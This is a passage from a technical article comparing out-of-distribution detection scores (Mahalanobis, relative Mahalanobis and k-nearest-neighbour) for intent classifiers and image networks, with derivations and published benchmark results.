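| 50 in Banking77 | Other Banking77 intents | 59.7% | 79.1% |
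| 50 in Banking77 | CLINC150 out-of-scope | 70.3% | 94.0% |

In every pair of rows, the system did worse on both measures when the unknown requests came from the same domain. More training data did not solve the problem. RoBERTa assigned higher confidence to the similar unknown requests when trained on all the training requests than when trained on five per intent.

RoBERTa tended to confuse each withheld intent with one or two particular known ones, such as "bill due" with "bill balance". To test whether shared keywords were the cause, Zhang and colleagues listed the words that the most often confused pairs had in common, blanked out the top five from the unknown requests and ran the classifier again. RoBERTa still confused most of the pairs. It assigned one request about when to pay a water bill to "bill balance" with a probability of 0.84, even after "bill", "pay" and other shared words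 were removed.

The experiment shows that keyword overlap is not the only cause, but it doesn't identify the others. The word "water" remained and may itself suggest a bill. A sentence full of blanks is also unlike anything in the training data, and softmax probabilities can be high for such inputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested only softmax confidence, so their results are only indirect evidence about the Mahalanobis score. A request can have high softmax confidence and still lie outside the known clusters. In the two-dimensional example, point B had a softmax probability of almost 1 but a Mahalanobis score of 25. A distance would help with the banking requests if they are like point B, but not if they have the same features as known requests.

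### Recent tests of distance scores

Tests from 2025 and 2026 do not settle this question, because none of them measures the ordinary Mahalanobis score on similar unknown intents alone.

Rashwan and colleagues report results on Banking77 for the detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from all layers without using intent labels. With three quarters of the intents known, its F1 on unknown requests was 33.4, compared with 46.1 for MSP. Rejecting every request would have scored higher, at about 40 if the test contained only banking requests and about 63 if it also included CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, as they say it did. But this detector also did badly on CLINC150, where the ordinary score does well, so its failure on Banking77 may have little to do with how similar the intents are.

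The multi-cluster method of Xu and colleagues applies a simplified Mahalanobis distance to features from an encoder that was not fine-tuned. On Banking77, its F1 on unknown requests fell from 94.0 to 86.5 as the share of known intents rose from a quarter to three quarters. Scores also fell for five of the seven competing methods, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to greater overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests. However, the unknown requests also became rarer, which lowers F1 by itself. Rejecting every request would give an F1 that falls from about 86 to 40 over the same range.

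Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with *OpenAutoNLU*, a software library that trains intent classifiers automatically. The library fine-tunes BERT-base and detects OOD requests with the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which does not use the intent labels. Its OOD F1 was 43.3 on Banking77 and 37.8 on HWU64, another intent dataset, but 76.1 on SNIPS.

Only a third of the OOD inputs behind these figures were requests for held-out intents. Another third came from a different dataset, and the rest were random letters. Arshinov and colleagues do not report separate results for the three groups. They also tuned the threshold on random letters, which are much easier to detect than unsupported banking requests.

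The test set contained only about as many OOD requests as examples of one of the larger intents, and F1 is low when OOD requests are rare. With 20 known requests for every OOD one, a detector that caught 90% of the OOD requests and rejected 5% of the known ones would have an F1 of only about 62. The marginal version of the distance may also be wrong for this task, since it did little better than chance on similar image classes.

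### Why a high CLINC150 score does not carry over

An AUROC is an average over all pairs of known and OOD requests, so many easy requests can outweigh a few hard ones. Suppose that 5% of CLINC150's OOD requests closely resemble a known intent, and that the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 70% on these and 99.9% on the others. The overall figure would be

$$0.05 \times 70\% + 0.95 \times 99.9\% \approx 98.4\%$$

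This matches what Podolskiy and colleagues measured for RoBERTa. If half of an assistant's OOD requests were hard, the same detector would have an AUROC of about 85%.

The share of hard requests in CLINC150 is unknown. *Agentic Clustering* describes many out-of-scope requests as close to a known intent, though few relate to banking.

CLINC150 also teaches the encoder finer distinctions than a small assistant's training data would. Its 150 intents include both "bill balance" and "bill due", so the encoder has to learn to separate them. When Zhang and colleagues withheld "bill due" from training, the encoder no longer had to learn that distinction, and the two intents became one of the most often confused pairs.

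A developer can better estimate how well the score detects requests close to the known intents by withholding one intent that has close neighbours among the others, retraining the classifier and testing the score on the withheld requests. The result can depend on which intent is withheld, as it does on SNIPS, and repeating the test with several intents would show by how much.

The same reasoning suggests a partial remedy, which is to train the encoder on common unsupported requests as labelled intents. If users often ask the assistant to read their messages aloud, the developer could collect examples and add a "read text" intent that leads to a polite refusal. The encoder would then have to separate requests to read messages from requests to send them. None of the studies discussed here tests this remedy, and it covers only unsupported requests that the developer can foresee.

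## Relative Mahalanobis distance

Whereas training on extra intents changes the features, Ren and colleagues changed only the score, to better detect OOD inputs that resemble the known classes. Their relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is the ordinary Mahalanobis score minus the marginal distance, which comes from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features.

### The algorithm

1. For a new request with feature vector $h$, compute the squared distance $\text{MD}_k(h)$ to every class mean, as for the ordinary score.

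2. Compute the marginal distance $\text{MD}_0(h)$, which uses the overall mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$.

3. Subtract, and reject the request if the result is above a threshold:

$$\text{RMD}(h) = \min_k \text{MD}_k(h) - \text{MD}_0(h)$$

The method needs no OOD examples and has nothing to tune except the threshold. $\text{MD}_0$ is the same for every intent, so subtracting it doesn't change which intent is nearest. RMD can be negative, and the chi-squared threshold no longer applies, so developers have to set the threshold on held-out known requests.

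Up to a constant and a factor, RMD is a log likelihood ratio. Write $p_k$ for the Gaussian density of class $k$, $p_0$ for the density of the single Gaussian, and $\text{RMD}_k$ for $\text{MD}_k - \text{MD}_0$. Taking the logarithm of both densities gives

$$\text{RMD}_k(h) = -2 \log \frac{p_k(h)}{p_0(h)} + \log \frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

The last term is the same for every request, so it has no effect on the ranking. The idea comes from work on generative models, where an input's probability alone can be a poor guide to whether it is OOD. Gangal and colleagues used a similar ratio, between the probabilities assigned by two language models, to detect OOD requests in ROSTD.

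The ratio also replaces a doubtful assumption about OOD inputs. Ray assumed that they are spread evenly over the feature space in arguing that the smallest Mahalanobis distance is the optimal test. Using RMD corresponds to assuming that they follow the broad Gaussian $p_0$, which covers the same region as the known classes.

Linderman and colleagues make this precise with a model in which the means of all classes, including unseen ones, come from one broad Gaussian. They prove that the log-odds of an input belonging to a known class closely track RMD if the classes are equally large, have many examples and are far apart relative to their spread. On the CIFAR image benchmarks, the two scores' AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 points. For an assistant, the model implies that unsupported intents differ from supported ones in much the same ways as supported intents differ from each other.

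### The diagnosis on CIFAR-100

Ren and colleagues developed RMD after studying a case where Mahalanobis distance performed poorly on images. They trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and split the Mahalanobis score into one term per eigen-direction. In the 120 directions with the highest variance, the terms were clearly larger for OOD images than for CIFAR-100 images. In the remaining directions, the averages were about the same, but these terms still made up much of the total score and obscured the difference. The AUROC was only 74.98%, and RMD raised it to 81.08%.

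Ren and colleagues showed how this happens in a simulation with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the first feature, the two known classes had means of −1 and 1, and the OOD points had means of −3 and 3. All other features had a mean of 0. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 83.13%, and RMD reached 100%.

The Gaussian model predicts the first figure from the simulation, an AUROC of about 83%. A typical OOD point is 2 away from the nearest class mean in the first feature, or eight standard deviations, which adds 64 to its score. But the score of a known point is a sum of 1,024 squared deviations and has a standard deviation of about 45, so the two groups overlap. With RMD, the other 1,023 features cancel almost completely. An OOD point at 3 in the first feature scores about 55, and a known point at 1 in that feature scores about −1.

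OOD points have a high RMD because the broad Gaussian fits them much better than either class Gaussian does. In the published plot, known points are near zero and OOD points are well above. This contradicts Ren and colleagues, who explain the separation by saying that the ratio is near zero for OOD points because neither Gaussian fits them.

The simulation favours RMD by design, because the OOD points differ from the known ones only in the feature that separates the classes. If the OOD points were instead shifted eight standard deviations in the second feature, the Mahalanobis score would still reach about 83%, but RMD would cancel the shift and fall to about 50%.

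Keeping only the highest-variance directions also removes the noise. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this partial distance reached its highest AUROC, 79.72%, with 76 directions. That is slightly below RMD, and finding the best number of directions requires OOD examples. Dropping the highest-variance directions made detection worse. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the opposite on images of house numbers, which look very different from the known images.

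The subtraction also helped when Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a normalising flow, a more flexible density model, but the gain was smaller (from 76.10% to 78.34%).

### What the subtraction keeps

In the simulation, the features are independent and only one of them separates the classes, but the cancellation is more general. The following derivation, which is not in Ren and colleagues' paper, requires only their definitions and an invertible $\Sigma$, with no Gaussian assumption.

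The total covariance is the shared covariance plus the spread of the class means:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B, \qquad B = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N} (\mu_k - \mu_0)(\mu_k - \mu_0)^\top$$

There are no cross terms because the deviations within each class add up to zero. Now choose new axes that scale out the shared covariance, so that $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix, and rotate them until $B$ is diagonal. Let $t_j$ be the coordinate of $h$ on axis $j$, measured from the overall mean, let $m_{kj}$ be that of the mean of class $k$, and let $\beta_j$ be the variance of the class means along the axis. The two distances become

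$$\text{MD}_k(h) = \sum_j (t_j - m_{kj})^2, \qquad \text{MD}_0(h) = \sum_j \frac{t_j^2}{1+\beta_j}$$

With $K$ classes, the class means differ along at most $K-1$ axes. On all the others, $\beta_j$ and every $m_{kj}$ are zero. Both distances then contain the same term, $t_j^2$, and it cancels. What remains is

$$\text{RMD}_k(h) = \sum_{j:\, \beta_j > 0} \left[ (t_j - m_{kj})^2 - \frac{t_j^2}{1+\beta_j} \right]$$

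The axes in this sum span the discriminant subspace, which contains the directions along which the class means differ once the shared covariance is scaled out. With CLINC150's 150 intents, RMD uses at most 149 of the 768 dimensions. A request's deviation in the other 619 does not affect its score.

RMD also gives less weight to axes that separate the classes only weakly. If $\beta_j$ is large, the subtracted term is small and the axis counts almost as much as in the ordinary score. If $\beta_j$ is close to zero, the two terms nearly cancel.

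In the two-dimensional example, the subtraction gives the following scores.

| New request | Mahalanobis score | Marginal distance | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 0) | 1 | 1.47 | −0.47 |
| B (4, 0.5) | 25 | 25.94 | −0.94 |
| C (0, 0) | 16 | 0 | 16 |

RMD detects point C, which lies between the two intents, but misses point B, which has the highest Mahalanobis score of the three points. The second feature cancels out in the subtraction, so a request at (4, 50) would also score −0.94, even though it is 500 standard deviations from the nearest intent.

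The softmax probabilities derived from Gaussian classes depend on the same subspace, so under that model RMD uses no information that is unavailable to MSP, though it uses it differently. A request at (10, 0) gets a softmax probability of almost exactly 1 for "transfer money", but its RMD is about 30 because it lies far beyond that intent's mean.

### Not the leading components

The discriminant subspace can differ from the leading components of the shared covariance, because that covariance describes the spread within classes, not the differences between their means. In the example they coincide because the first feature has the higher variance and also separates the intents. If the class means were (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) with the same shared covariance, the second feature would separate the intents. RMD would keep that feature, while a partial distance restricted to the leading component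 would drop it.

The 120 useful directions on CIFAR-100 are therefore not the ones RMD keeps, since it keeps at most 99. Ren and colleagues' plot of RMD per direction is also only an approximation. They subtract a separate one-dimensional Gaussian in each eigen-direction of $\Sigma$, which gives the true RMD only if $\Sigma_0$ has the same eigen-directions.

*WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an OOD detector for images, scales out the shared covariance and then measures the distance to the nearest class mean within the most discriminative directions and the distance to the overall mean within the remaining directions. With ImageNet as the known data, the first distance worked better on three of six OOD datasets and the second worked better on the other three.

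For a ResNet-50, the remainder that RMD discards detected OOD images nearly as well on its own as the full Mahalanobis score did, with an average AUROC of 86.56% compared with 86.64%. A weighted sum of the two distances reached 87.23%.

Whether discarding it improves detection depends on how the OOD signal divides between the two parts. If the features are Gaussian and the 150 intents are well separated, the Mahalanobis scores of known requests have a standard deviation of about 39. Their RMD scores have a standard deviation of only about 17, because RMD sums over 149 directions instead of 768. RMD then separates OOD requests from known ones by more standard deviations if more than about 44% of the OOD requests' extra squared distance lies in the discriminant subspace.

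### Intents and DNA

Ren and colleagues tested RMD on CLINC150 with BERT and on a DNA task, which uses 250-letter sequences from ten known types of bacteria and 60 unknown ones. For the DNA task, they pre-trained a BERT-style network on DNA and trained a convolutional network from scratch. The table shows the AUROC in percent.

| Data and network | Mahalanobis | RMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, BERT before fine-tuning | 75.48 | 91.98 | – |
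| CLINC150, BERT after fine-tuning | 97.92 | 97.62 | 96.99 |
| DNA, BERT-style network before fine-tuning | 48.46 | 60.36 | – |
| DNA, BERT-style network after fine-tuning | 55.87 | 72.04 | 72.02 |
| DNA, convolutional network | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |

Without fine-tuning, RMD cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs on CLINC150 from 24.5% to 8.0%. The original BERT's features reflect many properties of a sentence that have little to do with its intent and that vary among known and OOD requests alike. The derivation suggests that RMD helps because it uses the labels to find the directions in which the intents differ and ignores the rest. This is a crude substitute for fine-tuning, which uses the same labels to change the encoder itself.

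After fine-tuning, RMD no longer helps. The Mahalanobis score outperforms it by 0.3 points, but Ren and colleagues give no standard deviations, so their order could easily change with another training run. Both are slightly better than MSP.

On DNA, RMD had a large advantage with all three sets of features. After fine-tuning, it also matched MSP almost exactly, as one might expect of two scores that rely on similar directions. But the two scores can differ. With BiT, a fine-tuned image network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, RMD reached 94.94% and MSP reached 85.65%.

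### When longer training hurts

The low Mahalanobis results on DNA depend on when training stops. After 50,000 steps, the convolutional network classified 82.20% of the test sequences correctly, and its Mahalanobis AUROC was 66.19%. By 500,000 steps, its accuracy had risen to 85.71%, but the AUROC had fallen to 53.10%. RMD improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

The BERT-style network behaved similarly. Its Mahalanobis score peaked at 77.49% early in fine-tuning and ended at 55.87%. RMD ended at 72.04%, which is below the Mahalanobis peak, but RMD has the advantage that developers can train for accuracy without needing OOD examples to decide when to stop.

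Overfitting is a plausible cause of the decline, though Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation. After 500,000 steps, the convolutional network classified 99.96% of its training sequences correctly, and the features of such a network may vary much less on training data than on new data. If so, every new sequence, whether or not it comes from a known class, deviates strongly in directions where the training features hardly vary. With ten classes, the contributions from all but at most nine directions cancel in RMD, so most of these deviations do not affect it.

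### Why fine-tuning removes the advantage on intents

Ren and colleagues conjecture that after fine-tuning, most features become able to distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. They also suggest that fine-tuning removes disruptive features that cannot.

The derivation rules out the reading of this conjecture in which longer training makes most of BERT's 768 dimensions separate the intents. The means of 150 intents can differ along at most 149 directions, however long the training lasts. Shrinking the variation in the other directions would not remove their noise from the Mahalanobis distance, because the distance divides by the variance in each direction.

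However, fine-tuning can change where the OOD requests lie. They may move so far from the class means within the discriminant subspace that noise from the other 619 directions hardly matters. They may also start to deviate in those 619 directions, and RMD then discards signal along with noise.

On CLINC150, the low-variance signal in fine-tuned RoBERTa suggests that deviations outside the discriminant subspace are useful, while RMD's 97.62% with BERT shows that the 149 directions inside it are also enough to detect most OOD requests. The Mahalanobis score is by definition the sum of RMD and the marginal distance, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that the marginal distance worked about as well as the full score. Each part can therefore detect OOD requests without the other, although the evidence comes from two different encoders.

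An image transformer shows the same change. Before fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 67.19% using the Mahalanobis score and 79.91% using RMD. After fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis score was slightly ahead, at 94.42% to RMD's 93.09%. The DNA results are the exception. RMD's advantage there grew from 12 to 16 points, so fine-tuning on labels doesn't guarantee that the ordinary score catches up.

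None of these experiments separately tests requests for unsupported intents that closely resemble supported ones. RMD might help with a request that, like point C, falls between two known intents, if noise in the other directions keeps the ordinary score from detecting it. It cannot help when the fine-tuned model gives the request the same features as requests for a known intent.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

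More recent comparisons of RMD with the ordinary score come mainly from image models. Janiak and colleagues tested both scores on models with and without fine-tuning on the 1,000 known ImageNet classes. The table shows the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that keeps 95% of the known images, averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Image model | Not fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | Not fine-tuned, RMD | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned, RMD |
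|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02 | 56.5% | 36.7% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| ViT | 53.2% | 39.8% | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| BEiTv2 | 43.6% | 33.1% | 40.2% | 39.1% |

"Not fine-tuned" here means only that the model was not trained further on the 1,000 known classes. All three models had already learned from the labels of a larger version of ImageNet. RMD reduced their errors by 10 to 20 points but made little difference for the fine-tuned versions. However, RMD made results worse for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. The share of OOD images it accepted rose from 33.8% to 41.4%.

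The exact cancellation can't explain the gains in the table, because the means of 1,000 classes can differ along all 768 dimensions. RMD can only reduce the weight of axes where the class means differ little compared with the spread within each class. Janiak and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to push the class means apart while preserving the spread within classes. This makes the $\beta_j$ larger, so the subtracted term shrinks and RMD approaches the ordinary score. Ren and colleagues' conjecture fits these models better than it fits CLINC150, because most features in these models can become discriminative.

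Smaller image networks trained from scratch can also benefit. Linderman and colleagues report the following AUROC values for a ResNet-18 trained on each CIFAR dataset.

| Known images | OOD images | Mahalanobis | RMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 85.41% | 89.83% | 88.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.15% | 92.42% | 91.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 58.86% | 80.17% | 80.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 69.29% | 82.97% | 78.88% |

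RMD improved results on far-OOD images even though, as point B shows, it can miss extreme deviations. Images that differ greatly from the known ones usually differ in many directions at once, including some that separate the classes. On near-OOD images with CIFAR-100, RMD corrected a serious failure of the Mahalanobis score but did no better than MSP.

Scaling the feature vectors to unit length often helps more than the subtraction does. Müller and Hein also tested RMD on their 44 ImageNet networks, with and without this scaling. The table shows the average share of OOD images accepted.

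| Score | All five OOD datasets | NINCO only |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| RMD | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| RMD, unit length | 38.9% | 43.2% |

With the original features, RMD has a clear advantage only on NINCO. With unit-length features, it is worse on average and about equal on NINCO. Using RMD and scaling features to unit length may partly correct the same problem, because an unusually long or short feature vector affects both distances, and some of the effect cancels when RMD subtracts one from the other.

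*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) provides indirect evidence about the discarded directions. For fine-tuned image transformers, most of the best detectors measure how poorly a few main directions reconstruct a feature vector. These detectors respond to deviations outside those directions, many of which RMD may ignore.

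### Versions for generated text

Researchers have also adapted RMD to language models that generate text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) applies it to the features of the input and output texts. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a distance for each generated token and averages the results to estimate whether an answer is true.

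These tasks have no intents to serve as classes, so all the training data belongs to one class. The class Gaussian is then identical to the background Gaussian fitted to all the training data, and RMD is zero for every input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) avoids this by fitting the background Gaussian to a broad, general-purpose collection of text instead.

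That choice also changes what the score measures. The covariance of another collection is not the shared covariance plus the spread of the class means, so the contributions to the two distances from directions outside the discriminant subspace no longer have to cancel. An intent classifier could also use a background fitted to general conversation. The score would then compare how typical a request is of a known intent with how typical it is of general conversation, and it could detect deviations like that of point B.

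## Nearest-neighbour scores

Relative Mahalanobis distance still relies on Gaussians, one for each intent and one for all the training data. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score measures how far a new request lies from individual training requests, without using any Gaussians. Sun and colleagues developed it for image classifiers, partly because the classifiers' features had failed a normality test.

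### The algorithm

1. Run all the training requests through the encoder and divide each feature vector by its length, $z_i = h_i / \|h_i\|$.

2. Store these unit vectors. The score does not need their labels.

3. Scale the feature vector of a new request in the same way to get $z$, and compute its distance to every stored vector.

4. Sort the distances and use the $k$-th smallest as the OOD score:

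$$\text{kNN}(h) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

5. Reject the request if the score is above a threshold.

The threshold has to come from held-out requests. A training request would find itself among the stored vectors at a distance of zero.

For unit vectors, $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$, so the score depends only on angles. On an ImageNet network, scaling the features to unit length cut the share of OOD images accepted by 61 percentage points, at a threshold that keeps 95% of the known images. Sun and colleagues explain that known images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, which can put known images far apart even when their vectors point in similar directions. For example, two known vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart. An OOD vector of length 2, at 73 degrees from one of them, is closer to it, at a distance of 9.6. After scaling, the distances are 1.00 and 1.19,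 so the OOD vector is farther away.

### Choosing k

Sun and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, each smaller than the number of training images in a typical class. Averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest vectors worked about as well as using only the distance to the $k$-th.

On text, Uppaal and colleagues found that $k = 1$ worked best. With a RoBERTa fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, detection stayed good until $k$ reached the size of a class, about 400 to 600 posts, and then got worse. Beyond that point, the $k$-th neighbour of a known post belongs to another topic, so the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is large for both known and OOD posts.

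CLINC150 has only 100 training requests per intent, so the $k = 200$ used for CIFAR-100 would be far too high. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, requests have an average cosine of 0.96 with their class mean. If their deviations from the mean are unrelated, two requests with the same intent have a cosine of about $0.96^2 \approx 0.92$ and are about 0.4 apart. Requests with different intents are nearly perpendicular, or about 1.4 apart. Once $k$ exceeds 100, the $k$th neighbour must have a different intent, so even an ordinary request scores about 1.4.

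A very small $k$ is also a problem, because with $k = 1$ a single stray request in the training data makes everything near it look familiar.

### No assumed shape, but still assumptions

The $k$-th distance works as a rough measure of density. If $n$ stored vectors have $d$ features each, and the $k$-th nearest lies at a distance $r_k$, the estimated density at $z$ is

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{c\, n\, r_k^{\,d-1}}$$

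where $c$ is a constant. The exponent is $d-1$ because unit vectors lie on the surface of a sphere. The formula makes no reference to means, covariances or ellipsoids, so a class can have any shape.

Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r_k$ gives the same decisions as the optimal test based on this estimated density. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where known inputs are rare. Ray's argument for the Mahalanobis score relied on a similar assumption, and this one is just as doubtful.

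The estimate also needs a dense sample. According to the formula, doubling the density with 768 features shortens $r_k$ by only 0.09%, which is far too little to detect with 15,000 requests. Real features presumably vary mainly along far fewer directions, so doubling the density changes the distance more.

A single threshold also treats all intents as equally dense. If users phrase one intent in many different ways, its training requests lie further apart, and the detector will reject more of its valid requests. The local outlier factor, an older method, corrects for this by comparing a point's distances with those of its neighbours. In an image test with CIFAR-10 as the known data, however, it had an AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 97.9% for kNN on the same features.

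kNN uses plain distance between unit vectors, which assumes that a shift of a given size matters equally in every direction. This assumption is the main difference from the Mahalanobis score.

### Two requests that separate the scores

Suppose customers report a lost card either as a statement ("my card is gone") or as a command ("block my card"). Along one feature, the statements lie around −1 and the commands around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the class mean is 0. A strange request at 0 is ten standard deviations from both groups, but this feature adds nothing to its Mahalanobis distance from the class mean, whatever the covariance. The kNN score can detect the request because no stored request is nearby.

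The opposite failure occurs in directions where known requests hardly vary. Suppose that, within each intent, 100 of the 768 features have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 668 have a standard deviation of 0.01. For simplicity, this example omits the scaling to unit length. A new request is typical except for a shift of 0.1 in one of the 668 features. This shift of ten standard deviations adds 100 to the Mahalanobis score, or about 2.6 times the standard deviation of known scores. But the squared distance between two requests with the same intent is about 200, almost all of it from the first 100 features. The shift adds only 0.01 to that, so kNN doesn't detect it.

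kNN would also detect the shift if there were only two or three features and the sample were dense, because some stored requests would closely match the new one in every other feature. No stored request matches that closely when there are 100 widely varying features and 100 requests per intent.

### Storage and speed

The kNN detector has to store all 15,000 of CLINC150's training vectors. These contain 11.5 million numbers, which take about 46 MB at four bytes each. The Mahalanobis detector needs 150 class means and one 768 × 768 matrix, which take about 3 MB. Each additional training request adds 3 KB to the kNN detector but nothing to the Mahalanobis detector, unless the request belongs to a new intent.

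Both figures are small compared with the encoder, since RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters, or 500 MB at the same precision. The search is also fast. With more than a million stored ImageNet vectors, Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image for kNN, compared with 7.0 for MSP. Their Mahalanobis detector took 35.8 milliseconds, probably because of how it was implemented, since the formula requires far fewer multiplications than comparing an input with a million vectors.

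Sun and colleagues also tried storing only a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors and reducing $k$ from 1,000 to 10. The share of OOD images accepted barely changed, from 54.7% to 54.3%. This shortcut would not suit CLINC150, where 1% of the training set is 150 requests, or one per intent on average.

### Comparisons on text

Uppaal and colleagues computed both scores on RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. The table shows some of their results. "Accepted" is the share of OOD texts accepted at a threshold that keeps 95% of the known texts.

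| Known texts | OOD texts | Fine-tuned | AUROC, kNN | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Accepted, kNN | Accepted, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from news and Wikipedia (RTE) | Yes | 92.2% | 94.5% | 41.0% | 28.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | CLINC150's out-of-scope requests | Yes | 95.3% | 96.4% | 24.7% | 18.9% |
| Long film reviews | Short film-review excerpts | Yes | 86.5% | 89.3% | 74.1% | 61.8% |
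| News in some categories | News in other categories | Yes | 92.5% | 87.7% | 46.5% | 46.7% |
| News in some categories | News in other categories | No | 81.6% | 55.0% | 84.5% | 93.9% |

When the OOD texts came from another dataset, the Mahalanobis score won on all eight pairs after fine-tuning, by 0.8 to 2.8 points of AUROC. On unseen news categories from the same source, kNN won by about five points. (The fine-tuned news figures may contain the copying error mentioned earlier, but a separate set of results for cross-entropy gives 92.4% for kNN and 88.7% for the Mahalanobis score.)

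The news result is more relevant to an assistant, whose users mostly send requests similar in style to the training data. At the threshold in the table, the two detectors accept almost the same share of unknown articles, so a developer who wants to keep 95% of supported requests would gain almost nothing from kNN here. kNN does better at stricter thresholds. Average precision, with known articles as the positive class, was 92% for kNN and 82% for the Mahalanobis score. This suggests that the Mahalanobis score ranked a fair number of unknown articles as more typical than most known ones.

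The gap between the scores also depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. After one epoch on the news categories, AUROC was 92.7% for kNN and 82.9% for the Mahalanobis score. After ten epochs, kNN's AUROC had hardly changed, while the Mahalanobis score's had risen to 88.7%. Meanwhile, the average angle between an article and its class mean fell from 38 to 24 degrees. Tighter clusters may be easier to describe with a mean and a shared covariance, whereas kNN already worked well on the looser ones.

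In these experiments, the kNN score uses unit-length features and the Mahalanobis score uses the original features, so some of kNN's advantage on news could come from the scaling rather than from the neighbours. Uppaal and colleagues did not include a Mahalanobis score on unit-length features, which would separate the two effects.

Zhou and colleagues tested a similar rule, the cosine score, which is the highest cosine similarity between a new text and any known validation text. This is equivalent to kNN with $k = 1$. On RoBERTa-large with cross-entropy training, its AUROC averaged 98.2% over four datasets, compared with 98.5% for the Mahalanobis score. The cosine score accepted 9.7% of OOD texts, and the Mahalanobis score accepted 7.3%. The cosine score did slightly better only on the TREC questions, where the covariance estimate was unreliable.

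The cosine score did this well even though the search covered only the small validation sets. However, all the OOD texts in this comparison came from other tasks. Zhou and colleagues did not report the cosine score for their harder test with held-out classes, where it might have differed more from the Mahalanobis score.

### Results on images

The original evidence for kNN came from images, and its advantage over the Mahalanobis score varied by dataset. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 using cross-entropy, kNN accepted 29.2% of OOD images on average and the Mahalanobis score accepted 37.9%. The Mahalanobis score accepted fewer on three of the five OOD datasets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but very poor results on the other two, such as 83.5% on photographs of places, raised its average. Training with a loss that pulls images of the same class together lowered kNN's average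 to 11.1%, a larger improvement than switching from the Mahalanobis score to kNN.

The Mahalanobis score did better in later comparisons with many more image networks. Müller and Hein tested both scores on 44 networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows the share of OOD images accepted, averaged over five datasets.

| Image network | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
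| Average of 44 | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 47.5% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained to pull classes together | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |

The kNN score beat the ordinary Mahalanobis score on only nine of the 44 networks, and it never beat the unit-length version. The comparison in the last column is fairer because both scores there use only the direction of the feature vectors. The 14-point difference in the averages suggests that accounting for the covariance helps more on these networks than being able to follow clusters of any shape.

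Comparing the two scores on unscaled features can be misleading. With the ResNet-50, the kNN score is 48 points better than the Mahalanobis score without scaling, but worse once the features for the Mahalanobis score are scaled.

Fine-tuning alone can also change which score performs better. With the first ViT-B network, the Mahalanobis score accepts less than half as many OOD images as kNN, but with the second, kNN is better by almost seven points.

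On CIFAR-100, kNN and the ordinary Mahalanobis score performed similarly, accepting 50.9% and 52.5% of OOD images on average over eight image networks, while the unit-length Mahalanobis score accepted 44.1%. Janiak and colleagues found a small advantage for the Mahalanobis score on 12 ImageNet transformers, with 37.2% against 40.1% for kNN. The kNN score did better on three of the 12, by at most one point, and did worse by 12 points on one vision transformer.

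### Predicting which detector will work

If the best detector depends on the network, a developer needs a way to choose one without OOD examples. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict the best detector from the features of known images. They compared 22 detectors across four image datasets and several training methods. The detectors included NNGuide, which combines similarity to the nearest training images with the classifier's confidence, but not plain kNN.

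On convolutional networks, logit-based scores did best when the OOD images resembled the known ones, though NNGuide was often among the best too. NNGuide and other scores based on feature geometry became more competitive when the OOD images were more distant. On fine-tuned vision transformers, reconstruction-based detectors usually did best, and the Mahalanobis score was rarely among the best, even with unit-length features. In a separate test on ImageNet, however, the Mahalanobis score with unit-length features ranked first most often.

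Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used eight measures of neural collapse to predict a shortlist of about eight detectors for each network. They fitted the predictor on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed detector did, reducing the average shortfall by 55–80%.

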